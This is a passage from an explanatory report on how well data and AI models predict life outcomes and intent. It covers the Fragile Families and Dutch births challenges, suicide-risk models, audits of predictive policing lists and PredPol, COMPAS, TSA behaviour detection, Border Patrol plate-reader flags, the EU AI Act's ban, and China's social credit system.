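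The choice of measure can't explain everything, because interviews scored about 15 points higher than demographics when both scores were adjusted the same way. Two hours of open conversation may contain information that questionnaires miss. The interviews may also have covered some of the same ground as the test questions, or the LLM may have seen results from such a famous survey in its training data. Peng and colleagues note that they could not check how far the interviews overlapped with the test because the data are not public. All of these studies mainly compare simulations with what people say. A twin that perfectly matched a person's answer of "very likely to apply" would still mispredict their behavior if they meant to apply and never did.

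### Grades and births

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data on thousands of US children born around 2000 to predict six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. To predict a child's average grade at age 15, they had 12,942 pieces of information about the child and family from birth to age 9. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended much more on which family was being predicted than on the method a team used.

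The best model for grades had an R² of 0.19 on children it had not seen, on a scale where 0 means no better than giving everyone the average grade and 1 means perfect prediction. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many for whom the best model had been badly wrong. They divide the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

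E[(Y - f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) - E[Y | X])²]

X is the information about a child, Y is the child's actual grade and f(X) is the predicted grade. The first term on the right is how much grades vary among children with identical recorded information. The researchers call this irreducible error, because no method can remove it without different information. The second term, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the true average grade for such children.

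The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error. The first was events that happened after the data ended. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy the researchers call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. His grades were low because he attended online school that term from the basement, where he often played video games. They recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

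The second source was factors nobody had measured, such as an elderly neighbor who got a girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The third was overly crude measurements. A girl called Hennessey had chosen the lowest option, "not very close", to describe her relationship with a mother who ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted 2.71 and she reported 1.25.

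A bad grade is easy to explain after the fact, and many children who lose a parent do not start failing. The researchers reduced the risk of false explanations by not telling the main interviewer the child's grades. The interviews still cannot establish how much of the error came from each source.

Collecting more information about each person would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. If each of the 12,942 pieces of information had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. For most children, a model would therefore have few or no similar children to learn from. Solving this problem would take data on a huge number of people or a very good theory of which information matters.

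*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which of the country's residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Some had official registers covering the family, education, work, income and housing of almost 6 million people. Others had a long-running survey that also covered health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children, but it had known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

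| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Share of predicted births that happened | 55% | 91% |
| Share of actual births that the model predicted | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

F1 here is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the third and fourth rows of the table. A high F1 is easier to get when the outcome is more common, as it was in the survey, so the table exaggerates the survey's advantage. When the researchers adjusted the survey data to the base rate in the registers, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69. They also tested both models on the same group of survey participants, and the survey model's errors were again smaller. Overall, predictions from a survey of about a thousand people appear to have been slightly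 better than predictions from a whole country's records.

Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people what they intended. A model that used only whether and when people said they intended to have a child reached an F1 of 0.64 on the survey data, and only 38% of the competitors' survey models beat it. Two of the best models performed substantially worse when Sivak and colleagues removed the questions about intentions. Having a child is a rare decision, unlike a habit, and the records of someone who has just decided to try for one may look the same as those of someone who has not.

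People's answers were still imperfect, although a "no" was again usually accurate. Of 337 partnered women who said they did not expect another child, 12 had one within three years.

### Suicide and self-harm

Suicide is much rarer than birth, and people at risk may not tell anyone about their plans. Hospitals want to identify these patients to offer them more support, and machine learning seemed likely to work better than the questionnaires clinicians have used for decades. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that the models were no better than the questionnaires.

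Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the models flagged 45% to 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and 5% to 9% of those who did not. Because these outcomes are rare, only 6% to 17% of the people flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

Here too, the chance that a flag is correct depends on the base rate. Spittal and colleagues calculated what would happen if flagged people had ten times their group's overall odds of the outcome, about as good as the best pooled result in their review. In the general population, about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year, and 0.1% of flagged people would. Among patients discharged from hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year, and 17% of flagged patients would. About 16% of the same group return to hospital after harming themselves again, and 66% of patients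 flagged for that outcome would.

Other reviews sound more optimistic. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how often a model ranks the right person higher in a pair, as in Kosinski and colleagues' Facebook test. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* gives a pooled AUC of 0.84 for models that predict suicide attempts, and Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, found 0.83 for the models that performed relatively well in their review. AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so a model can have an AUC of 0.84 and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. The studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.93.

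The design of some studies also inflates their accuracy. Researchers often select equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, which makes a flag look far more reliable than it would be in a hospital. Spittal and colleagues judged most of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who comes in after self-harm and offer them all effective follow-up care, instead of using a score to decide who gets it.

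### Does the limit lie in the data or in life?

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) dispute conclusions that life outcomes are unpredictable. They distinguish error from lack of knowledge, which better data and methods could remove, from error due to real randomness. Nobody can measure the random error until all the removable error is gone, so nobody can say how close today's models are to the limit. They argue that errors that look irreducible with one dataset may disappear with another, and worry that people who accept such errors as irreducible will give up on predictions that could help prevent harm.

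Lundberg and colleagues would accept part of this, since they define irreducible error relative to the information available. But they expect low accuracy to be normal for predictions of life outcomes from long-running surveys, apart from exceptions such as very short time spans or outcomes that closely follow their own past values. Yan and Rahal, by contrast, pointed to unusual administrative data and generative AI as approaches that were beginning to allow high accuracy.

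The Dutch competition, in which Rahal also took part, tested both of those approaches. A fine-tuned LLM and a model designed to read whole life histories each reached an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a conventional method. Training on more than about 100,000 people barely improved the results, and all of the top five register models missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The teams submitted their models in 2024, and LLMs have improved a great deal since then. Better models could extract more from the same records, but they could not recover an intention that had no effect on what was recorded.

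Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurate predictions could be with all the relevant information. They simulated people whose age, relationship status and intention were known exactly and who always acted on their intentions. Errors could then come only from chance in when a couple conceived, whether a pregnancy was lost and whether contraception failed. The best possible F1 on the survey data is about 0.94 if 1% of births are assumed to result from failed contraception, and about 0.86 if 17% are. The higher figure of 17% is the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned.

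The best survey model reached 0.76, so chance in conception and pregnancy can explain only part of its errors. The real ceiling may be lower, because the simulation leaves out people changing their minds, separating, or losing their jobs. It could also be higher, because some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as how easily a couple conceives, may depend on genes or health that doctors could measure. Sivak and Stulp (2026) suggest in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* that the modest accuracy may reflect "the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The simulation supports this for some of the error, but a substantial part could come from missing data.

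Both explanations are probably right, to degrees that vary by outcome. Missing data is the more promising explanation when people already know something their records do not show, such as a plan to have a child. An organization could then improve its predictions by asking them or by collecting more sensitive records. The organizers of the Dutch competition left out data on prescriptions, medical treatment and healthcare costs for privacy reasons. More data would not have helped with the girl whose father died, because nothing had yet happened to record when the prediction was made.

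## What have audits of systems that predict crime or hostile intent found?

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen (place-based) or who will be involved in it (person-based). Killings and shootings are rare, so programs that try to predict them, like those that predict suicide, produce mostly false alarms. Police mistakes can do more harm, because a patient whom a hospital wrongly flags is offered unneeded help, while someone whom the police wrongly flag may face a search or a harsher charge. The police also write many of the records these programs learn from. Inspectors, researchers and journalists have checked several such systems, along with a US program meant to spot hostile intent at airports.

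### Lists of people in Chicago and Los Angeles

In March 2013 the Chicago police began sending district commanders a Strategic Subject List, which named people at high risk of being murdered. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model behind the list. For each person with an arrest record, the model counted how many of the people arrested with them, and of the people arrested with those people, had later become homicide victims. It gave more weight to recent arrests. It used no information about what anyone planned to do.

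Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. The police had put 426 people on the list but left off some with similar scores, so the researchers could compare those listed with unlisted people who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories.

Over the next year Chicago had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were on the list. About 0.7% of the people listed were killed, compared with 0.4% of the 17,754 other arrestees who had at least one link to a victim and 0.003% of residents without a criminal record. The model identified a group at much higher risk than the public, but it missed more than 99% of the victims. Being listed made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and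 most told officers to contact the people listed.

People on the list were, however, about 2.9 times as likely as similar people to be arrested for a shooting, though the numbers are small, with nine such arrests on the list and five in the matched group. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, which was meant to identify likely victims. This is a plausible explanation for the difference.

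The Chicago police replied that RAND had studied an early version that had since "evolved greatly", and that the model used no data on race or income (Fortune, 2016). The model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far higher than 0.7%, but it counts shooters as well as people who were shot, and covers a longer period. No outside evaluator had checked versions 2 to 5 when the program ended.

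The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviewed the last two versions of the models and called their scores unreliable. These versions scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, including people arrested for non-violent offenses, and 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. People who had been shot but never arrested had no score. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The models also counted arrests that did not lead to a conviction, so an arrest could raise the score of someone who was later acquitted.

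Misunderstandings made this worse. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had identified only 16.3% as confirmed members. Officers quoted scores in arrest reports, and the county sheriff and prosecutors could see the scores. People who received an official warning because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The department shut the program down in November 2019.

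Los Angeles used a simpler method, in which analysts added up points by hand. Its Chronic Offender Program gave a person five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on record, plus one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. From 2017 it gave five points for every recent violent arrest and every incident involving a gun. Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points.

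The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that two of the eight areas inspectors visited did not use the points at all, while three included people arrested only for property crimes. The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had zero points. Among the 255 with a detailed breakdown, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime. For most people, being listed led to few contacts with the police, partly because officers who went looking for them usually failed to find them.

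The inspectors could not tell whether the program reduced crime. Its designers had credited the wider operation, which also sent patrols to areas with gun crime, with cutting homicides in the pilot area by 56%, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But from 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the operation's target zones and by 4% outside them. According to CNN (2019), the police chief, Michel Moore, told the commission that data-driven policing would improve community safety, but he also welcomed the audit. He then planned to end the person-based program, according to Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*.

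### Do scores beat human judgment?

These failures could be due to bad records and poor management. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, allows a cleaner test of the predictions themselves. Reoffending is much more common than murder, so low base rates are less of a problem.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave their sex, age and criminal history but not their race, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. The researchers pooled the answers of 20 people about each defendant. The pooled guesses were right 67.0% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time on the same defendants. A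 formula that used only age and the number of past convictions did about as well, at 66.8%.

COMPAS and the pooled human guesses both wrongly flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend more often than white defendants who did not. COMPAS flagged 40.4% of these Black defendants and 25.4% of these white defendants. The pooled guesses flagged 37.1% and 27.2%, even though the participants did not know anyone's race. Criminal history probably accounts for much of the difference, because it varies by race in the records.

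The result is weaker evidence against scoring than it appears, because participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem got nearly the same result under the same conditions, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people received no feedback. A statistical score can therefore be better than an unaided guess and still be wrong about roughly a third of defendants. "Reoffended" means that the authorities recorded a new offense, so every accuracy figure here measures how well a method predicts recorded offenses.

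### Avon and Somerset's models

Police in Avon and Somerset, in south-west England, built at least 23 predictive models, including ones for burglary, domestic abuse and missing people. The magazine WIRED and Liberty Investigates, a British nonprofit newsroom, obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the models and gave them to Eticas, an AI auditing firm (Wilding and Burgess, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*).

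Eticas concluded that most of the models produced many false alarms. The burglary model had a positive predictive value below 10% for more than three years. The police told the reporters that they never deployed it, and that an automated process kept grading an old file. The Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, did better. About three in four of the people it flagged went on to offend, although it flagged only one in three of those who offended. Its higher positive predictive value may be partly due to a higher base rate of offending among the people it scored. The police told one man that he had no score because they had not linked him to any offense in two years, which suggests that the model scores people with recent links to crime.

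The force and Bristol City Council also built two models to find children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The models used school absences, mental health records, rent arrears and other council data. A former council manager said social workers already knew most of what the models showed. The models got worse after the police decided to score children across five council areas. The police could not get data from the other councils, so the models then relied on police records alone. One council worker noticed that recent victims of sexual offenses scored lower than people who had committed burglaries. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023.

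Independent reviewers could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. A police tool that compared average scores for white people and people of color showed no significant difference. As Eticas pointed out, this does not rule out discrimination. A model could give both groups the same average score and still wrongly flag one of them more often.

### Forecasting places

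Place-based systems do not name individuals. The best known was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which marked small boxes on a map where a given type of crime was most likely during a shift. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

The idea behind it resembles the way seismologists model aftershocks. One crime makes another nearby more likely for a while, for instance because a burglar returns to a street that proved easy. In the version that PredPol's founders published, the expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

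λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μₙ is the box's long-run rate and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, each at a time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. The software ranks boxes by λ, and the police patrol those at the top.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compares 23,631 of these forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there in 2018. The reporters left out the few boxes that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime in type, box and shift. The match rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

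People report fewer than half of crimes to the police, so the true rate could be about twice as high, but still only around 1%. A high rate was impossible because the software produced about 80 forecasts a day, and Plainfield never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day. A low rate also does not show whether the forecasts beat chance, because a box can have several times the average crime risk and still have no crime on almost every shift. Plainfield's police said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so the check provides little evidence about whether patrols based on them would reduce crime.

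In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler and colleagues tested a crime-prediction algorithm in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as an analyst using the police's usual methods. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analyst's predictions had no significant effect. This is the strongest evidence in favor of predictive policing because the experiment was randomized, but some of the researchers had developed the software and had an interest in its success.

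The two findings are compatible because the trials compared an algorithm with an analyst, and an algorithm can be wrong less often than an analyst even if both are wrong about most boxes. If an analyst's forecasts were correct 0.5% of the time and an algorithm's 1%, the algorithm would be right twice as often, but officers would still usually find nothing. The software also has much more data to learn from in a large city with many car thefts than in a suburb. When officers in Elgin, Illinois, questioned its forecasts, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

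Other evidence on place-based forecasting is mixed. RAND evaluated an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which police used a model to choose blocks for extra attention. Property crime did not fall relative to areas where police used ordinary maps of crime hot spots. Saunders and colleagues note that the model may not have worked, the police may not have followed the plan, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that about 74% of recorded visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. The two most visited boxes contained police buildings.

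Police leaders and companies still argue that forecasts help short-staffed departments use their officers well. Andy Marsh, who led the Avon and Somerset police and now runs the national standards body for police in England and Wales, wants to test about 100 AI tools already in use and spread those that work. The British government has backed this effort with a £75 million body called PoliceAI. R Street Institute, a US policy organization, argues for person-based prediction by citing a review of two dozen evaluations of focused deterrence, in which police directly warn the people at highest risk and offer them social services. Most of those programs clearly reduced violence. In the evaluations that Saunders and colleagues reviewed, though, police and community groups chose the people without a predictive model.

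Forecasts can also guide changes that do not involve patrols. Newark, New Jersey, analyzed where aggravated assaults happened and found that many took place in vacant lots. A housing organization then used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. A mistake in this kind of forecast wastes some money but does not lead police to question anyone.

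### How patrols produce the records that justify them

Critics of predictive policing often argue that it creates a feedback loop. Officers find more offenses where they patrol, those offenses enter the records, and the model uses the records to recommend more patrols in the same place. Whether this happens depends on where the records come from and how closely police follow the forecasts.

Suppose neighborhoods A and B each have 100 offenses per month. In the first month, police spend 60% of their patrol time in A. The number of offenses officers detect in a neighborhood is proportional to the time they patrol it, and would be 40 per month if they spent all their time there. Residents may also report 30 offenses per month in each neighborhood, no matter where the patrols go.

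| How police record crime and choose patrols | A's share of patrols, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only officers' own detections; patrols in proportion to records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detections and residents' reports; patrols in proportion to records | 60% | 54% | 51.6% |
| Detections and residents' reports; all patrols to the neighborhood with more records | 60% | 100% | 100% |

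In the first row, officers detect 24 offenses in A and 16 in B, so A again has 60% of the records and the police never learn that the neighborhoods are equally dangerous. In the second row, residents' reports add 30 offenses to each neighborhood, which brings the totals to 54 and 46 and gradually corrects the imbalance. In the third row, every patrol goes to A in month 2 because A had a small lead in month 1. Officers then record 70 offenses in A and 30 in B, which appears to confirm the decision.

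The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the neighborhoods really do differ. If A has 20% more crime than B, it has 54.5% of all offenses but ends up with about 57.5% of the patrols under the second rule. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) proposes a remedy, giving less weight to offenses that officers discover in places where the software had sent them.

The example suggests that the danger is greatest for offenses that officers mostly discover for themselves, such as drug possession. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The method would have sent officers to Black residents' neighborhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although surveys suggested that drug use was similar across groups. This was a simulation, and the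 company did not sell its software for drug crime. Los Angeles used PredPol for thefts of and from vehicles, which victims have good reason to report, so the loop should have been weaker there.

Victims' reports are also skewed. The Markup cites a US government finding that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and wealthier ones. An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods in 38 cities.

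Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler examined arrests in the Los Angeles trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). They found no significant difference in the proportion of minority residents among those arrested when officers followed the algorithm rather than the department's ordinary practice. Officers made more arrests in the predicted locations, which the researchers attributed to higher crime there. The comparison suggests that the software did not make existing patterns worse, but it cannot show that those patterns were fair.

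Person-based lists can produce a loop more directly. In Los Angeles, written guidance suggested that officers who saw a listed person might stop them, conduct a "field interview" and let them go. Analysts counted some field interviews, generally those that mentioned a gun, as "quality police contacts" worth a point each. In Chicago, being on the list made a person 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police over the next year. Arrests overall did not rise significantly, so the evidence for a complete loop is limited. But if officers search the list for suspects after a shooting, they will arrest some listed people they would otherwise have overlooked, and those arrests will count as correct predictions.

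### Looking for hostile intent at airports

Police forecasts mostly predict events, but the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to detect intent through a program called SPOT. From 2007 it stationed officers at airport checkpoints to watch for behavior that might reveal stress, fear or deception, and ultimately "mal-intent". Officers learned 94 signs, assessed the average passenger in less than 30 seconds and added up points for the signs they saw. They patted down passengers with enough points, searched their bags and interviewed them casually, and sometimes referred them to the police.

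The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the program in *Aviation Security* (2013). It reviewed four analyses that together covered more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who judged from behavior alone were right 54% of the time, about the same as guessing, and training did not help. Those studies were about lies concerning the past or present, and GAO found little research on whether behavior reveals what someone intends to do later.

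The TSA's own records also gave little evidence that the method works. Over two years at 49 airports, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those selected. The listed reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, false documents and undeclared cash. Catching a drug smuggler, who may well be nervous at a checkpoint, does not show that the method can find a terrorist. TSA officials said they could not tell whether any referral had led to a terrorism case, because other agencies rarely told them the outcome.

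A study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security found that SPOT identified more high-risk passengers than random selection did. GAO judged the study inconclusive. Officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, which could have affected how they searched them, and some did not follow the random procedure. At one airport, they called out numbers that felt random, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. A study of a similar program abroad initially found that officers chose better than chance, but the advantage disappeared when researchers compared their choices with passengers who had similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the original result to profiling.

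TSA's behavior detection program had cost about $900 million by 2012. The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the program's funding, and TSA later revised its list of behavioral signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the new list.

### Drivers flagged for their travel

The US Border Patrol now looks for suspicious intent in records of where people drive. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras, many hidden in traffic barrels, that read license plates on roads far from the border. An algorithm flags vehicles whose starting point, destination or route looks suspicious. Short trips to the border region, backcountry roads and rental cars can attract attention. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing'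 Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reports that Border Patrol units also analyze people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

The stops usually have an official reason, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Police call them "whisper" or "wall" stops, because they wall off the real reason. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico, for going 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search. It turned up thousands of dollars in cash but no contraband, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. His employer said customers had paid in cash. Prosecutors never charged him, but the company's owner estimates he spent about $20,000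 on legal fees.

Nobody outside the agency knows how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. A Texas sheriff's deputy who searched another flagged driver, Alek Schott, and found nothing said afterwards that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These figures may describe different kinds of stop, and none comes from an audit. If the police report gives speeding as the reason for a stop, a failed search is not recorded as a false alarm, so nobody can calculate the flags' positive predictive value.

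A driver's consent matters because a prediction that flags the driver usually does not by itself allow a search. Without a warrant or consent, US police generally need probable cause, meaning specific grounds to believe that a car contains evidence of a crime. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop a car for a real traffic violation even if they had another motive. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), it ruled that voluntary consent makes a search lawful, and that police do not have to tell people they can refuse. Police can therefore act on a prediction too weak to justify a search by stopping the driver for a minor violation and searching the car if the driver consents.

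The driver's "yes" has some value as consent, because the driver knows that an officer will look through the car and may be glad to get the search over with. But the driver thinks the encounter began with a traffic violation. Someone who knew that a federal agency had picked them out in advance might refuse, call a lawyer or explain the trip before answering questions. The officer has withheld the fact most relevant to the decision. Under the GDPR, which does not govern these stops, consent is not informed if the person does not know its purpose. At most, the driver has agreed to this one search, not to years of plate records or to being flagged.

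Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, told Tau and Burke that federal law and a strict policy framework govern its plate readers, and that it withholds details for national security reasons. Smugglers could use a published list of suspicious routes to avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep the criteria secret but a weaker reason to hide from a driver, after a search, that a flag prompted it. A driver who never learns of the flag cannot challenge it in court or correct any mistake behind it. Former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing how it used the cameras.

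### What the EU AI Act bans

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. As in the GDPR, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act's explanatory text gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough on their own for such an assessment.

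The Act makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police could, for example, use AI to analyze evidence about a suspect whom witnesses had already identified. The ban does not cover predictions about companies, such as a search for fraud in suspicious transactions, or tools that help customs officers find drugs on known smuggling routes. It also generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, because they do not assess a particular person. No part of the Act applies to systems used exclusively for national security.

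Because of the word "solely", an AI system that combined a person's profile with facts about a specific crime could escape the ban. It would instead fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require documentation, accuracy testing and human oversight. A list like Chicago's would be a hard case because it profiled people by scoring them automatically from personal data, but that data included arrests, which are records of alleged crimes. A lawyer could argue that an arrest is an objective fact linked to criminal activity. The better argument is that an old arrest that never led to a conviction shows little about a future shooting, and that the exception for such facts concerns a crime already under investigation.

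Flags from license plate readers would raise a similar question. A system that marked a stretch of road as a smuggling route would be allowed, while one that rated a driver as a likely smuggler based only on their movements would probably be banned. A flag on a particular car falls between the two, because it formally concerns a vehicle but leads the police to question the driver.

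## What does China's social credit system score?

Many people outside China believe that its government gives every citizen a single score, which a computer calculates from camera footage, purchases and online comments. They believe this score decides who can travel, borrow money or get a good job. Mike Pence, then the US vice president, described "an Orwellian system" of this kind in a 2018 speech. Such a score would predict a whole population's loyalty from behavioral data, which goes far beyond anything the Chicago police attempted.

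Researchers who have studied the official documents found no single score. *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* (Creemers 2018) describes a set of separate projects run by central agencies, local governments and private companies. Some of these projects rate people, but most keep records of what people or companies have already done.

### The 2014 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the program in a planning outline for 2014 to 2020. Banks had no credit history for much of the population, and companies that sold unsafe food could close and reopen under another name. The government wanted to link official records to one identity number per person or company, so that a violation in one place would be visible elsewhere. In *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who has translated many of the documents, divides the system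 into financial credit reports, blacklists of people and companies that break the law, and moral education to encourage honesty.

The outline does not mention a score. Daum wrote that no other high-level document did either, but Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, cites one from late 2016 in which the State Council proposed exploring a "personal integrity" score. The popular picture therefore has some basis in an official idea, which several cities tried before the central government restricted it.

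### Blacklists

Blacklists are the most active part of the system. Each agency writes rules for its own field and usually lists people or companies only after a serious violation. Agreements between agencies can then extend the punishment to other fields. A company that sold contaminated food, for example, may find it harder to get permission to trade securities.

The courts run the most important list. It bars people from buying plane tickets and some other expensive things if a court has found that they could pay a debt or fine but refuse to. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS, which studies China, counts just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies in 28 model cities, or about 0.5% of their combined population. Between 70% and 90% of the listings were for unpaid court debts.

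These lists record official decisions and do not predict behavior. The courts' list comes closest to judging intent, because it depends on whether a debtor refused to pay or was unable to. But a court decides this about a particular debt, whereas a predictive model would estimate it from other debtors' records.

A blacklist can be unjust even if it only records past conduct. One company that failed to pay a fine of 600 yuan, less than $100, was put on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of billions. The city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting someone with suspected Covid-19. Some schools turned away children whose parents were on the debtors' list. In a 2018 interview with China Law & Policy, *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?*, Daum said that most blacklist rules require officials to warn people.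 A later analysis from the University of Cologne found few rules that require notice before or after a listing.

### Cities that give points

A few dozen cities also experimented with points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, planned to deduct points for littering or jaywalking. Suining reportedly deducted them for petitioning the government, a traditional way to complain to officials.

Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas conducted the most detailed study of such a system, examining the 2019 rules of a model city of one million people, which they gave the pseudonym "Meritown". According to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center, every adult started with 1,000 points and a grade of A, on a scale from AAA to D. The city had 124 rules that added points and 265 that deducted them. Police and banks supplied records, and neighborhood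 staff reported things like how residents disposed of their trash. People with an AAA got discounts on heating, and those with a D faced police monitoring.

The score was simple arithmetic. Nobody trained a model to predict which residents would later break the law, so a low score was not a forecast. The score combined unrelated acts into one judgment of a person. Someone could lose 50 points for abusing a family member and earn them back through volunteer work. Existing law punished 66% of the acts that lost people points, but not the rest. Two-thirds of the political offenses concerned petitioning, which is legal.

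In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, Horsley calls it a common error to think that political loyalty affects social credit. Her claim fits the national documents better than local practice. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, at least ten local governments had rules that punished petitioners and protesters. Meritown is an extreme case, since its rules covered a wider range of behavior than those of any other Chinese city.

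In 2019 the central government clarified that cities could not use scores to penalize people. Rongcheng changed its rules in 2021 so that residents had to apply for a score and could only gain rewards from it. MERICS compares the surviving city scores to airline loyalty programs. About 15% of people in Hangzhou had activated their scores, compared with 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu. Liu and Rona-Tas did their fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, while the restrictions were taking effect, so some of Meritown's penalties may have ended since.

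### Sesame Credit

The score that most resembles the popular idea of social credit came from a private company. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015 for users of its payment app. Customers who opted in received a score between 350 and 950, and a high score could let them rent things without a deposit or borrow more easily.

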